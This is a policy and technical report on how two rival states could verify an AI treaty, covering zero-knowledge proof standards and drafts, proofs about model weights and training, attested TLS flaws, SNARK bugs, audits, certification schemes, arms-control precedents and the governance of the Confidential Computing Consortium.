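1. A team submits an abstract of up to 350 words with a list of members and a timetable. The committee consults ZKProof's steering committee and editors, and approves the group or asks for changes.
2. The group writes a proposal that is as close as possible to a complete specification, and presents it at a public ZKProof event.
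3. The group waits at least 90 days for feedback. It then produces a draft, with a table showing how it dealt with each comment.
4. Once the committee accepts the draft, it issues an official call for comments, which stays open for at least another 90 days. The group revises the text again and documents every edit.
5. The committee consults the steering committee and editors again, then approves the specification or sends it back to an earlier step.

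An approved specification becomes version 1.0, and any reference code gets a permissive open-source licence. Comment periods for later versions can be shorter, but must last at least 30 days.

The procedure would suit a treaty well because B could look up every objection and see what the group did about it. But it is slow. ZKProof's example timetable allows 18 months for an initial draft, so with the two comment periods a specification would take at least two years, plus time for revisions and the wait for a suitable event.

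No specification appears to have completed this process. ZKProof's proposals page lists no proposals since the new procedure began, and ZKProof says only that it expects them to come from the working groups. It describes the procedure as early-stage and open to change.

An older list on the same page contains 20 proposals that ZKProof's workshops accepted between 2019 and 2021, three of them resubmissions. One proposal, which appeared at three workshops in a row, concerns "commit-and-prove" systems, in which a party proves something about data it committed to earlier. B's check has this form, since A committed to its model in March and must prove something about it in June. But these proposals were only guidelines for the community, and ZKProof expected them to need further work with standards bodies to become official.

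### What ZKProof has produced

ZKProof's main publication is the Community Reference, which explains the terminology, security properties, implementation and uses of zero-knowledge proofs. It grew out of ZKProof's first workshop, and version 0.1 compiled earlier documents (ZKProof, 2019). A talk at the third workshop in May 2020 was titled "Towards Version 1.0", but ZKProof's standards page still cites version 0.3. Negotiators could take definitions from the Community Reference, but two engineers who followed it would not necessarily build compatible software.

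ZKProof's Plonkish group has gone further and has a draft specification in its repository, *Plonkish Constraint Systems*. The group is also developing a reference implementation in Rust and a set of test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct results. Part of the work is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The group started from the version of Plonkish in Halo 2, an existing proof system. It has published no releases, and it warns that the software and specifications "have not been fully reviewed".

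The group also plans standard encodings for common cryptographic operations, including the SHA-2 hash functions and several signature types. These would help B. If A had published a SHA-256 hash of its model in March, a proof about that model would have to include the hash calculation, and a mistake in that part of the table could let A substitute other weights.

ZKProof's notes from the group's session at the sixth ZKProof workshop show why even the first module is taking time. Maller said it was difficult to decide whether to include optimisations, because they complicate the specification but some may be necessary. Participants also discussed whether a rule should be able to refer to neighbouring rows of the table. One thought designers would find this more intuitive, while another wanted to leave such details to the software that compiles the table, because fixing them in the standard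 might rule out better layouts. For a treaty, a simpler specification is preferable even if A's proofs take longer, because B's reviewers have to understand all of it.

ZKProof held its eighth workshop in Rome on 9 and 10 May 2026, with 42 accepted papers. ZKProof says its community has more than 1,000 members. The workshop's six main topics were four families of proof techniques, tools and formal verification, and applications. Machine learning was not a main topic. Talks on applications covered blockchain privacy and digital identity, the areas where companies already use zero-knowledge proofs.

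### The drafts that moved to the IRTF

The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) is a sister organisation of the IETF that does longer-term research. Its Crypto Forum Research Group describes cryptographic methods in documents that the IRTF can publish as RFCs. These RFCs are not IETF standards, but IETF standards often rely on them. TLS 1.3, for instance, uses elliptic curves from a Crypto Forum document.

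The group has adopted two drafts by Michele Orrù of CNRS, the French national research organisation, and Cathie Yun of Apple. Both replace earlier drafts with "zkproof" in their names, and they cover the subjects of two ZKProof working groups. One is the Fiat-Shamir draft, whose fourth revision came out on 2 November 2026. *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) dates from August and covers Schnorr's proof and related proofs. Orrù and Stephan Krenn submitted a proposal on sigma protocols to ZKProof's fourth workshop, so this work has been under way for more than five years.

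The sigma draft specifies a single protocol for proving knowledge of secret numbers that satisfy a system of linear equations. Schnorr's proof is the smallest case, with one secret and one equation. Other cases include range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits, and proofs about Pedersen commitments, which hide a number m as

C = m × G + r × H

where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that only A knows.

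These two tools could help with a limit on training computation. The sum of two Pedersen commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two hidden numbers. A could therefore commit to the number of operations in each training run, B could add the commitments, and A could prove that the total was below the limit without revealing any single figure. In the earlier example, A split one large run into two declared runs of 3.1 × 10^25 operations each. Under this method, it could not have proved that the total was below 5 × 10^25. The method does not show that the committed figures are true, so B would still need a counter or meter it trusted.

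The sigma draft is much too limited for a proof about a neural network, because the proof would grow with the size of the calculation. The April text of *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) also warns that a large quantum computer could solve the problem on which soundness depends. A could then forge proofs, but B could not use a quantum computer to extract A's secrets from any proofs, including old ones.

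Both drafts are in better condition than ZKProof's own documents. They contain test vectors, including "adversarial" ones, which are faulty proofs that correct software must reject. Test vectors fill most of the sigma draft's 97 pages, and B could use them to test checking software from any supplier. But the drafts are still changing. The April version of the sigma draft left users to pick their own identifiers for the protocol and the statement, while the November Fiat-Shamir draft recommends a procedure for deriving the session identifier.

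*Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026) describes a complete system from Google for proving that a secret input satisfies any given circuit, which is a program written as additions and multiplications. The system needs no setup, and its security rests only on the hash function. Both features would suit two states that do not trust each other, since neither could hold on to a secret number from a setup, and researchers generally expect good hash functions to withstand quantum computers. The draft refers to Orrù and Yun's text for the Fiat-Shamir step, and companion documents cover the circuit format and security parameters.

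The Longfellow draft combines the functions of ZKProof's last three modules in one design. This makes it less flexible than the modular plan, but B's reviewers have fewer interfaces between components to inspect. The draft is an individual submission that the Crypto Forum group has not adopted.

### NIST and ISO

NIST describes its collaboration with ZKProof as a "past interaction" that ran from 2019 to 2024. It now works on zero-knowledge proofs within a project on threshold schemes, which divide a secret key among several parties so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. NIST (2026) published the final call for submissions in January. Category S6 covers zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge, in which someone proves that they know a secret that fits public data. In NIST's example, the owner of an RSA key proves that its public number is the product of two suitable primes without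 revealing the primes.

NIST requires every team to present a preview before it can submit a full package. The package must contain a technical specification, open-source reference code, a report on experiments and notes on patent claims, and public analysis follows its submission. In 2026, the January workshop had 26 previews and a session on zero-knowledge proofs, and the July event had ten preview talks and a joint session on zero-knowledge proofs and another topic. NIST scheduled 24 more preview talks for 30 September to 13 October.

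NIST's call leads to a report that describes the submissions and may recommend further steps, but NIST is not promising a standard. A and B could still benefit, because each package would have most of what a treaty needs from a specification, and outside cryptographers would have had a reason to attack it. The main limitation is that NIST's examples concern proofs about keys and other ordinary cryptographic objects. These would help B check that A had generated a key properly, but not that A had run a particular model.

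ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27565 as a full International Standard in February 2026. The 37-page document gives guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect personal data, with examples such as proving one's age, taking part in an auction and paying with a central bank's digital currency. It explains what a proof system has to achieve and how to choose one, but does not specify a protocol that two independent teams could implement.

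The standard's vocabulary would also need care, because its definition of "trusted execution environment" comes from mobile payments. It defines the term as an aspect of a mobile device, which would exclude every server in A's data centres. The standard is also harder to reuse than ZKProof's documents, because ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the text and nobody may reproduce it without permission.

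An older ISO/IEC standard, *Mechanisms using zero-knowledge techniques* (2009), does specify mechanisms that a person or device can use to prove its identity. Some are based on the same mathematical problem as Schnorr's proof. B might use one to confirm that it was communicating with a particular inspection device. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered a project to revise the standard.

### The missing specification for AI

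If all five SNARK modules were finished, B would have a standard way to prove statements about tables of numbers, but no standard way to turn "this answer came from the March model" into such a table. The statement would be something like "the model with weight commitment W, given input X, produces output Y." Engineers would have to define each part, and B's software could not compare proofs that used different definitions.

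#### Number formats

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, depending on which parts of the processor finish first.

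SNARKs use whole numbers modulo a large prime, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Existing systems for proving AI calculations therefore convert the model first, for example by multiplying every weight by 1,000 and rounding, so that 0.7312 becomes 731. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that all the earlier systems it compares prove a converted calculation of this kind rather than the one the GPU performed.

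Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference acceptable when a model answers questions. For B, it would be acceptable only if the March tests had covered the converted model, and the same condition applies to a quantized model. A standard would have to specify the scale, the rounding rule and how to handle numbers that become too large. It would also need rules for functions such as exponentials, which proof systems usually approximate or look up in a table of values.

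#### Commitments to weights

The simplest commitment is a SHA-256 hash of the model file, but proving that hash inside a SNARK takes a lot of computation. Designers often prefer hash functions made for the arithmetic of proof systems, such as Poseidon. They also tend to use a Merkle tree, which hashes each piece of the model separately, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The prover can then show that one layer belongs to the committed model without processing the other layers.

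As with attestation receipts, the standard would have to specify the hashing method, which in this case includes the order of the layers and the size of the pieces. If A had already published an ordinary hash for attestation, it would also need to prove once that the hash and the root were computed from the same weights.

#### What stays secret

A proof that hides a model's weights can still reveal its design. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing proofs for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, reveal the entire architecture, including the number and order of the layers. A company may regard its architecture as a trade secret, or a state as a military secret. A standard would have to specify which details the proof reveals, because B's software must be written to handle them.

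Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one input can have many correct outputs. The statement would therefore also have to include the random numbers A used and a rule for generating them. Without such a rule, A could try many random numbers and pick the answer it liked best, and the proof would still be valid.

#### Two attempts

*Verifiable ML Model Inference (ZKML)* (Aryaethn, 2025), a draft from the Ethereum blockchain community, comes close to a common format. It proposes a public registry in which each model has three hashes: one for the weights and architecture, one for the circuit, and one for the key used to check proofs. A fourth field identifies the proof system. A program can submit the output, a proof and a commitment to the input, and the checking software accepts or rejects them.

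A and B could borrow this structure, since a registry of approved models would need similar entries. But the draft defines no format for the proof or the output, treating both as strings of bytes, and it doesn't specify how to handle numbers or hash the weights. Its reference code contains a placeholder that accepts every proof. The draft also lets a model's owner replace the registered hashes. A treaty would have to forbid this, because otherwise A could register a new model in June under the old entry.

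The nearest 2026 effort is the June paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. It is a research proposal, not a draft standard, and it concerns training, but it addresses most of the open choices.

Before training starts, A would write a private, machine-readable description of one training step, including the model's architecture. It would then publish a single hash:

commitment = H( H(description) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the initial weights )

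Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. During training, A's machines would publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step, and devices on the network would record hashes of the traffic between servers. An auditor would later pick steps at random. A would rerun each one and prove that the results fit everything it had published, without revealing the description.

The proposal uses a zkVM, a proof system that can handle ordinary programs, and adds components that reproduce the floating-point arithmetic of AI chips. The numbers therefore don't have to be converted, and the proof covers the calculation the GPU actually performed. This requires A's machines to give exactly the same result every time. Enforcing that slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. For one common way of dividing a model among GPUs, Nvidia's software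 cannot yet ensure identical results without losing most of the bandwidth between chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The central engineering problem is that the auditor sees bytes moving between servers, while the proof is about tables of numbers, and nobody has defined exactly how one corresponds to the other. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each word), reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres, all of which frontier developers use.

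A future specification for answering questions could reuse the private description, the Merkle roots and the floating-point components. Before it is complete, A and B could begin with a joint set of test vectors: a few very small models, some inputs, the exact bits of each correct output, and a collection of false proofs that B's software must reject. Orrù and Yun have published such a collection for Schnorr's proof and its relatives.

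## Would existing audits and certificates count in a verification regime?

Existing audits and certificates would help state B decide where to look for problems, but B could accept few of them as proof. An audit records what one firm found in one version of the code, for a client worried about its own attackers. B can make better use of evidence it can check itself, such as a mathematical proof that software can recheck or a set of test inputs.

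| Kind of assurance | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a specification | Qualified readers have no unanswered objection to the text | Mistakes that arise only when someone writes the code |
| Formal analysis of a protocol | In a mathematical model, an attacker with stated powers cannot break a stated property | Attacks outside the model |
| Code audit | What specialists found in one version in the time they had | Flaws they overlooked, and anything changed since |
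| Conformance test | The software gives the right output for chosen inputs | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Government-backed certificate | A licensed laboratory checked a product against a published standard, and a government body accepted its report | Threats that the standard leaves out |

### Who pays for audits?

None of the three bodies audits systems in use. IETF reviewers read documents, and ZKProof has not yet approved a specification to audit against. The Confidential Computing Consortium's annual reviews do not test security, although its technical council has planned to pay for an audit of SPDM, the protocol for authenticating devices.

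Most audits come from specialist firms hired by a product's developers. Some of the most useful findings have come from uncommissioned work, including work by university researchers and by security firms that publish their discoveries to attract clients. These researchers choose their own targets, so B cannot plan on their work, and a regime would need its own audit budget.

The time an audit takes depends heavily on how much code lies inside the TEE. In June 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium reported on a talk by Nathaniel McCallum of AMD about the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. The cloud provider normally chooses this firmware, and the usual one, OVMF, has 3.6 million lines of code. McCallum demonstrated a replacement with about 12,000. At an assumed 1,000 lines a day, one auditor would need 12 working days to review the replacement and about 16 years to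 review OVMF.

### Badges and official guidance

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a Best Practices badge to open-source projects. Maintainers fill in a questionnaire, largely on their own word, about practices such as running automated tests and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. By early 2025, every project in the Confidential Computing Consortium had started or completed the questionnaire.

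In June 2026, SPDM-RS, the consortium's implementation of SPDM, met 97% of the badge criteria, and the Open Enclave SDK met 84%, up from 75%. These scores don't measure how much of the code anyone has checked. A project gets the basic badge only when it meets every required criterion, so if these scores are for that level, neither project had earned it. A high score gives B reason to expect that someone will answer a vulnerability report.

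The guidance for FIPS 140-3, the standard that the United States and Canada use for cryptographic modules, now also mentions SPDM's key exchange. A licensed laboratory tests each module, and the two governments certify a named version of it. The mention should make it easier for vendors to get products that use SPDM certified, but it does not certify SPDM-RS or establish that the firmware measurements a device sends over SPDM are accurate.

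European authorities have commented on confidential computing without certifying it. Sweden's data protection authority issued guidance in 2026 on using TEEs to process personal data off a company's premises. A spokesperson for Germany's information security office said that confidential computing alone cannot meet digital sovereignty requirements. Neither authority assessed whether the technology could withstand attacks by a state that owns the machines.

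### How formal analysis changed the IETF's drafts

Formal analysis has found serious flaws in attested TLS, which adds attestation to an encrypted connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several colleagues modelled the main designs in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues first examined an IETF draft that put attestation inside the TLS handshake. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that this draft and an Intel design both sent evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. B would have learned that some genuine TEE was running the approved program, but not whose machine it was. A could have diverted a connection meant for one server to another running the same program. The researchers presented the problem to the IETF in May 2025. *Identity Crisis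 in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) also proposed a new draft that moved attestation to after the handshake.

Repairing that flaw did not stop relay attacks, in which one machine presents another machine's evidence. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis of seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the handshake. All seven failed against an attacker who had obtained the honest machine's private key for connections. TLS derives the keys for later traffic from the whole handshake, so evidence signed partway through cannot cover those keys.

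An attacker might get the private key through a leak, or guess it if the machine generated it badly. Some AMD processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. The processor signs whatever value the software gives it, so valid evidence does not show that the key was hard to guess.

The researchers told a vendor about the relay flaw on 7 October 2025 and the IETF on 11 January 2026. The consortium's implementation used one of the seven methods, and its repository was archived on 22 July 2026. The IETF draft was withdrawn the next day, nine and a half months after the first disclosure. A successor draft ties the evidence to the connection differently and adds attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that the new tie still fails because it contains no secret shared by the two ends.

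Their document is an individual submission, and its lead author found the flaw and backs a competing design. It lists 14 published advisories, but some record the same flaw in different databases, and others cover several products from one company. The central finding has better support because a peer-reviewed conference accepted the paper, vendors acknowledged the vulnerability, and other IETF participants reproduced the result. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing, also accepts the finding in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, but points out that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself.

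According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed both companies' designs as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reported that a critical relay flaw affected only older versions of Contrast, which suggests that Edgeless Systems had fixed at least that one.

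These results also show how much the findings of a formal analysis depend on the properties it tests. The work on diversion did not find the relay flaw because it tested different properties. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, a separate study of Intel's TDX, found violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy that appeared only when the model included the machine's initialization. Earlier work had modelled only the attestation protocol. If a vendor tells B that a protocol is "formally verified", B should ask which properties the proof covers, at what stage the model begins, and which keys it assumes are safe.

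The IETF has responded by involving formal analysts earlier. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT, its working group on attested TLS, as the first IETF working group to have formal analysis in its charter. According to the minutes of SEAT's March 2026 meeting, a new participant had used the researchers' models and independently verified their alternative draft. B could make the same sort of repeat check before accepting any protocol.

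*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a remedy called TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to applications or TLS software. The tests used a processor from the Chinese company Hygon. If one of the rival states used Hygon chips and the other used Intel's, they would need a protocol that works on both.

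### What goes wrong in zero-knowledge systems

*SoK* (2024), a survey of security failures in SNARKs, used 107 audit reports among its sources. In 75 of those reports, the serious flaws concerned the SNARK itself. The rest described other problems, such as common faults in blockchain programs. The survey classified 141 vulnerabilities in all, most of them in circuits, the equations that express the program being proved.

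The sample includes only reports that described serious vulnerabilities, so the figure of 75 out of 107 is not a failure rate. Many of the bugs also lack a demonstrated exploit, so some may be harmless in practice.

A typical circuit bug is a missing rule. In the table for the model that multiplies its input by a secret weight and adds 2, row 1 computes 3 × 5 = 15, row 2 computes 15 + 2 = 17, and another rule makes row 2 start from row 1's output. If an engineer forgets that rule, A can start row 2 with 10 and "prove" that the output is 12, because each row is still correct by itself. Ordinary testing would never reveal the omission, because an honest prover always copies the right number.

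OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes a different failure in six zkVMs, proof systems that handle ordinary programs. All six could leave some of the claim's values out of the Fiat-Shamir hash, which let a dishonest prover forge a proof. According to rekt.news' *Default Settings*, each fix took one or two lines of code, and most teams had made theirs by January 2026.

Orrù and Yun's draft already forbids this error, but a conformance test with only valid proofs would not have caught it. The test would also need false proofs designed by someone who had thought of this mistake.

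A theoretical result from January 2025 is harder to guard against. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a widely used type of proof system built on a protocol called GKR. They showed that, whatever hash function such a system uses, someone can write a program for which the system will accept a proof of a false output. The program has to compute that hash function.

An attacker can also rewrite a harmless program into one with this weakness without changing the outputs it gives when run honestly, so B cannot approve a program just by testing its outputs. B's reviewers have to read the exact version that A will prove, and preferably write it themselves.

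AI has made such problems easier to search for. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes an AI auditor that found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, another zkVM. The flaw let a dishonest prover forge a kind of cryptographic equation, although the core proof system was sound. People at zkSecurity, Chaliasos and Pham's firm, confirmed the finding, and OpenVM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0. Both states could run such tools on every update, but A might find a flaw first and keep it secret.

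A successful forgery could go unnoticed for a long time. The survey of SNARK failures notes that privacy can make it especially hard to tell whether an attack has occurred. B sees only a valid proof, so it has no suspicious data to investigate.

### Are the assumptions behind hash-based proofs weaker?

Hash-based proofs are weaker than designers believed in 2024. Many of them depend on both a good hash function and a mathematical claim about Reed–Solomon codes, which store a polynomial as a list of many more values than are needed to determine it.

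Suppose 1,000 values are enough to determine a polynomial, and A commits to a list of 4,000 values. B's software checks random positions to test whether the list is close to that of a real polynomial. In simplified terms, proven results show that cheating has at most about a 1/2 chance of passing each check. A stronger, unproven conjecture put the limit at about 1/4.

proven: 128 checks give (1/2)^128 = 2^−128

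conjectured: 64 checks give (1/4)^64 = 2^−128

Designers could therefore halve the number of checks from 128 to 64 and still claim "128-bit" security, which means a one in 2^128 chance that a cheat succeeds. If only the proven bound holds, those 64 checks provide just 64 bits of security.

Crites and Stewart (2025) proved in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* that the strongest versions of the conjecture are false. Their paper was one of six on the subject that appeared within a short time, according to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found attacks that affect settings in which such proof systems operate in practice. A system tuned to the conjecture may therefore be less secure than advertised, though still more secure than the proven minimum.

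Developers have begun to aim for proven security levels. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, set targets of 100 bits of provable security by May 2026 and 128 by December, with a cap on proof size. It was unclear whether every team would meet the targets.

The change was still incomplete in August. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledged that the 128-bit guarantee of deployed systems "holds in full only if the conjectures do". It also opened a competition in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one standard example. Every entry is checked by the Lean proof checker, so B would not have to trust the competitor or the AI model behind a result.

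Other proof systems have more immediate problems. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the foundation urged users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their money. The service's cryptography uses an elliptic curve called BN254 rather than hashes, and today's computers can attack it. The foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. For a treaty, a hash-based system with fully proven settings still looks like the better choice, although its proofs are larger.

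### Why an audit does not transfer by itself

An audit covers one version of the code. If A installs an update, B knows only that the previous version passed. Even machine-checked proofs can lapse if the tools that check them go unmaintained. SPDM-RS's developers are considering two new verification tools because nobody maintains the older ones they used.

The auditor also assumes a particular attacker. Sardar and colleagues compare vulnerabilities using the industry's 0-to-10 severity scores. The relay flaw scores 7.5, but two physical attacks on TEEs, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, have no score because chip makers treat such attacks as out of scope. B would have to rank the physical attacks differently, since A owns the building and can open the machines.

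The client decides what the auditor examines. A company might order a review of a new library but not of the firmware beneath it, and the report would be accurate but would not cover the firmware. B would need to see the contract and the full findings as well as the summary, and A's suppliers might refuse to release them.

B may also distrust the auditor. A firm in A's territory needs a licence from A to operate, and A's government could order it to keep a discovery secret. A's intelligence services may know of weaknesses that no auditor knows about.

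After the US warning about cryptography in December 2026, a government negotiating with the United States could not tell whether a method that passed its audit last year was affected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) notes that the US National Security Agency did not specify which systems were affected. The agencies behind the warning did say that AI companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption.

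B can still use some of this material. Sardar and colleagues published their ProVerif models under an open licence, so B's experts can run them, change the attacker's powers and see which security properties fail. Orrù and Yun's faulty proofs are useful for the same reason. B can also use an audit report to see where earlier reviewers found problems.

### Certificates that governments already accept

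Governments accept each other's security certificates for computer products in one large scheme, which is based on an international standard called the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory tests a product against written requirements, and a national authority issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998, a certificate from one member counts in the others, so a vendor does not have to repeat the evaluation in every country.

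The arrangement has about 30 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and much of Europe. Some issue certificates, and others only accept them. Members periodically examine each other's certification bodies, which gives them grounds to rely on each other's work.

China and Russia are not members. China has adopted the criteria as a national standard, but other countries do not have to recognise its certificates. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have shared terms for describing an evaluation, but no mutual recognition of certificates.

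Even members of the Common Criteria recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates only within limits. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and the arrangement once covered certificates up to level 4. Since 2014, it has generally covered only those up to level 2, plus evaluations against requirements that members wrote jointly for a type of product. A level 2 evaluation checks that a product resists an attacker with basic skills and resources, far below those of a state. Members may also decline to recognise a certificate when a product will protect classified information.

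Even after decades of cooperation, allied governments don't automatically accept each other's assurances when their own secrets are at stake. Two rivals could adopt the practice of writing joint requirements for one type of product, such as a server that attests its model, but each would still want its own laboratory to do the testing.

### How arms control handles distrusted equipment

Nuclear arms control offers a closer precedent. An inspector may want to confirm that an object contains weapons plutonium, but measuring its radiation can reveal secrets about its design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, hides it, and displays only a yes or a no.

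Both the host state and the inspecting state have to accept the device. The host "certifies" that it will not leak secrets and is safe to use near a weapon. The inspector "authenticates" it by confirming that it measures what it should and that nobody has altered it. For a device that checks AI models, the host would certify that the device cannot leak the weights, and the inspector would authenticate that the hash it reports is correct.

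The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They produced prototypes but never put them into routine use. The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007 and designed an information barrier together, so that neither had to accept the other's finished product.

Joint design does not show that the device in the room matches the drawings. Random selection helps with that. Suppose A supplies ten identical devices. B picks one at random to install and takes four of the others home to dismantle. If A secretly altered two devices, its cheat works only if B installs one of them and doesn't dismantle the other:

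2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 11%

That is A's best chance. Altering one device succeeds 10% of the time, and altering three about 8%. B can lower A's chances further by dismantling more devices.

The calculation assumes that B can recognise an altered device. Destroying chips to examine them is acceptable here, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a weakness hidden in the original design would be in every copy, so comparing copies would not reveal it. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier based on a much simpler chip, the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors that experts can examine completely. The 6502 was also designed long before anyone could have planned to sabotage it for this use.

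An AI agreement could apply the whole procedure to a small device that stores a key or checks signatures, but could not apply it as thoroughly to the AI chips.

Someone has to guard the device after the examination. If A has it alone for a night, B can no longer be sure that it is unchanged, and if B has it alone, A may suspect that B has added a transmitter. Seals and shared custody address this but require people on site, and no software audit can replace these measures.

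### Should a regime reuse existing code?

Popular open-source code has many users with a reason to look for its faults. Outsiders found the flaws in attested TLS because the specifications and code were public. A secret treaty program might have contained the same relay flaw for years, and only the first state to find it would have known.

But sharing also spreads mistakes. Contrast, Cocos AI, the consortium's project and an updated Meta design all combined the same two values to tie evidence to a connection, and all were vulnerable. If A's and B's software had both come from that source, comparing their results would not have revealed the vulnerability.

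Writing new code does not solve this, because people make the same mistakes independently. Six zkVM teams, for example, made the same kind of error in different systems. A treaty team starting from scratch could easily have made it too, and would have had no community of users to notice. There is a stronger case for reusing well-studied specifications and code, and having each state write its own checking software from the shared specifications. Both states' programs should be tested against the same collection of false proofs and relayed evidence.

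A regime also needs a plan for when someone publishes a flaw in code it already uses. A would learn how to cheat at the same time as B learned what to fix, so the states would need a quick procedure for approving emergency updates. Blockchain developers can move fairly fast. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reports that after the American warning in December, Solana was aiming to give its users' assets quantum-resistant protection by March 2027.

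The states would also have to decide what to do about results they accepted before the repair. A Fiat-Shamir fix changes the challenges, so even honest old proofs no longer pass. A can produce new ones if it has kept the model, the inputs and the random numbers, and the agreement should require it to keep them. Attestation evidence can't be replaced this way because a machine can't attest now to what it was running earlier, so B would have to treat the whole affected period as unverified.

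## Who decides what goes into these specifications and code, and can rival states take part?

Engineers at technology companies make most decisions, and Chinese and American engineers already make some of them together. None of the three bodies reserves a vote for governments. States A and B could both send people to take part, but neither could order a change or veto one.

How people and companies gain influence depends on the body. A company can buy a vote in the Confidential Computing Consortium. In the IETF, which has no votes to buy, people gain influence by writing drafts and answering objections. ZKProof's committees choose their own members.

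### How votes work in the consortium

The consortium's charter, which the Linux Foundation publishes with its participation agreement, was last amended in May 2025. It ties voting rights to fees.

| Membership | Annual fee | Governing board | Technical council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | $60,000 | Appoints one voting member | Appoints one voting member |
| General | Up to $30,000, depending on number of employees | Elects one voting member for every ten General members, with a minimum of one and a maximum of four | No vote |
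| Associate (approved non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies) | None | No vote | No vote |

Premier members of the Confidential Computing Consortium initially commit for two years, and every member must also belong to the Linux Foundation. B's treaty office could join both for free as an Associate. The consortium invites all members to take part in its technical council and interest groups, so B's staff could comment on documents and help write them.

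Suppose the consortium has 8 Premier members and 20 General members. The Premier members appoint eight people to the board and the General members elect two, for a total of ten votes. Half of the board must be present for a decision, and a simple majority of those present settles most questions. Three people could therefore pass an ordinary motion at a meeting of five. An electronic vote needs a majority of the whole board, or six votes. Changing the charter requires two thirds of the whole board, or seven votes, and the Linux Foundation's approval.

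These numbers match the board listed on the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Leadership* page. The page lists eight Premier companies (AMD, Google, Huawei, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and TikTok) and two General representatives, who come from the smaller firms Hushmesh and Rivos. It is undated and omits Jens Albers of Fr0ntierX, who won a seat in November 2025. A ninth Premier member, Alpha Compute, joined in October 2026. If the General members still have two seats, the board now has 11 votes, and a charter change needs eight of them.

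Large American companies hold six of those votes, enough to pass ordinary business if they agree. Huawei and TikTok hold two votes between them and would need two allies to block a charter change. Nvidia is especially prominent, with employees serving as the board's vice-chair, the chair of the technical council and the chair of the outreach committee. The technical council's chair, Dan Middleton, will not stand again. B may reasonably want to know that the maker of many of the chips it would inspect has such a large role in the consortium.

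A state might be able to buy control of the board through companies it owns. The charter counts a company and its subsidiaries as one member, but it has no such rule for sister companies with the same owner. It also forbids the board to exclude applicants on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds. A state that owned six separate companies could therefore apply for six Premier seats, at a total of $360,000 a year. If all six were admitted, the board would have 17 votes and a charter change would need 12. The other members would have only 11, so the six companies could block any change by voting together. Twelve such companies, at $720,000 a year, would hold a majority.

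That majority would have less power than it seems. The Linux Foundation must approve the board's policies and has the final say over its money. More importantly, each project's maintainers, not the board, decide which changes to accept into the code. A hostile board could withhold funds or attention from a project, but the maintainers could copy the code and continue their work elsewhere.

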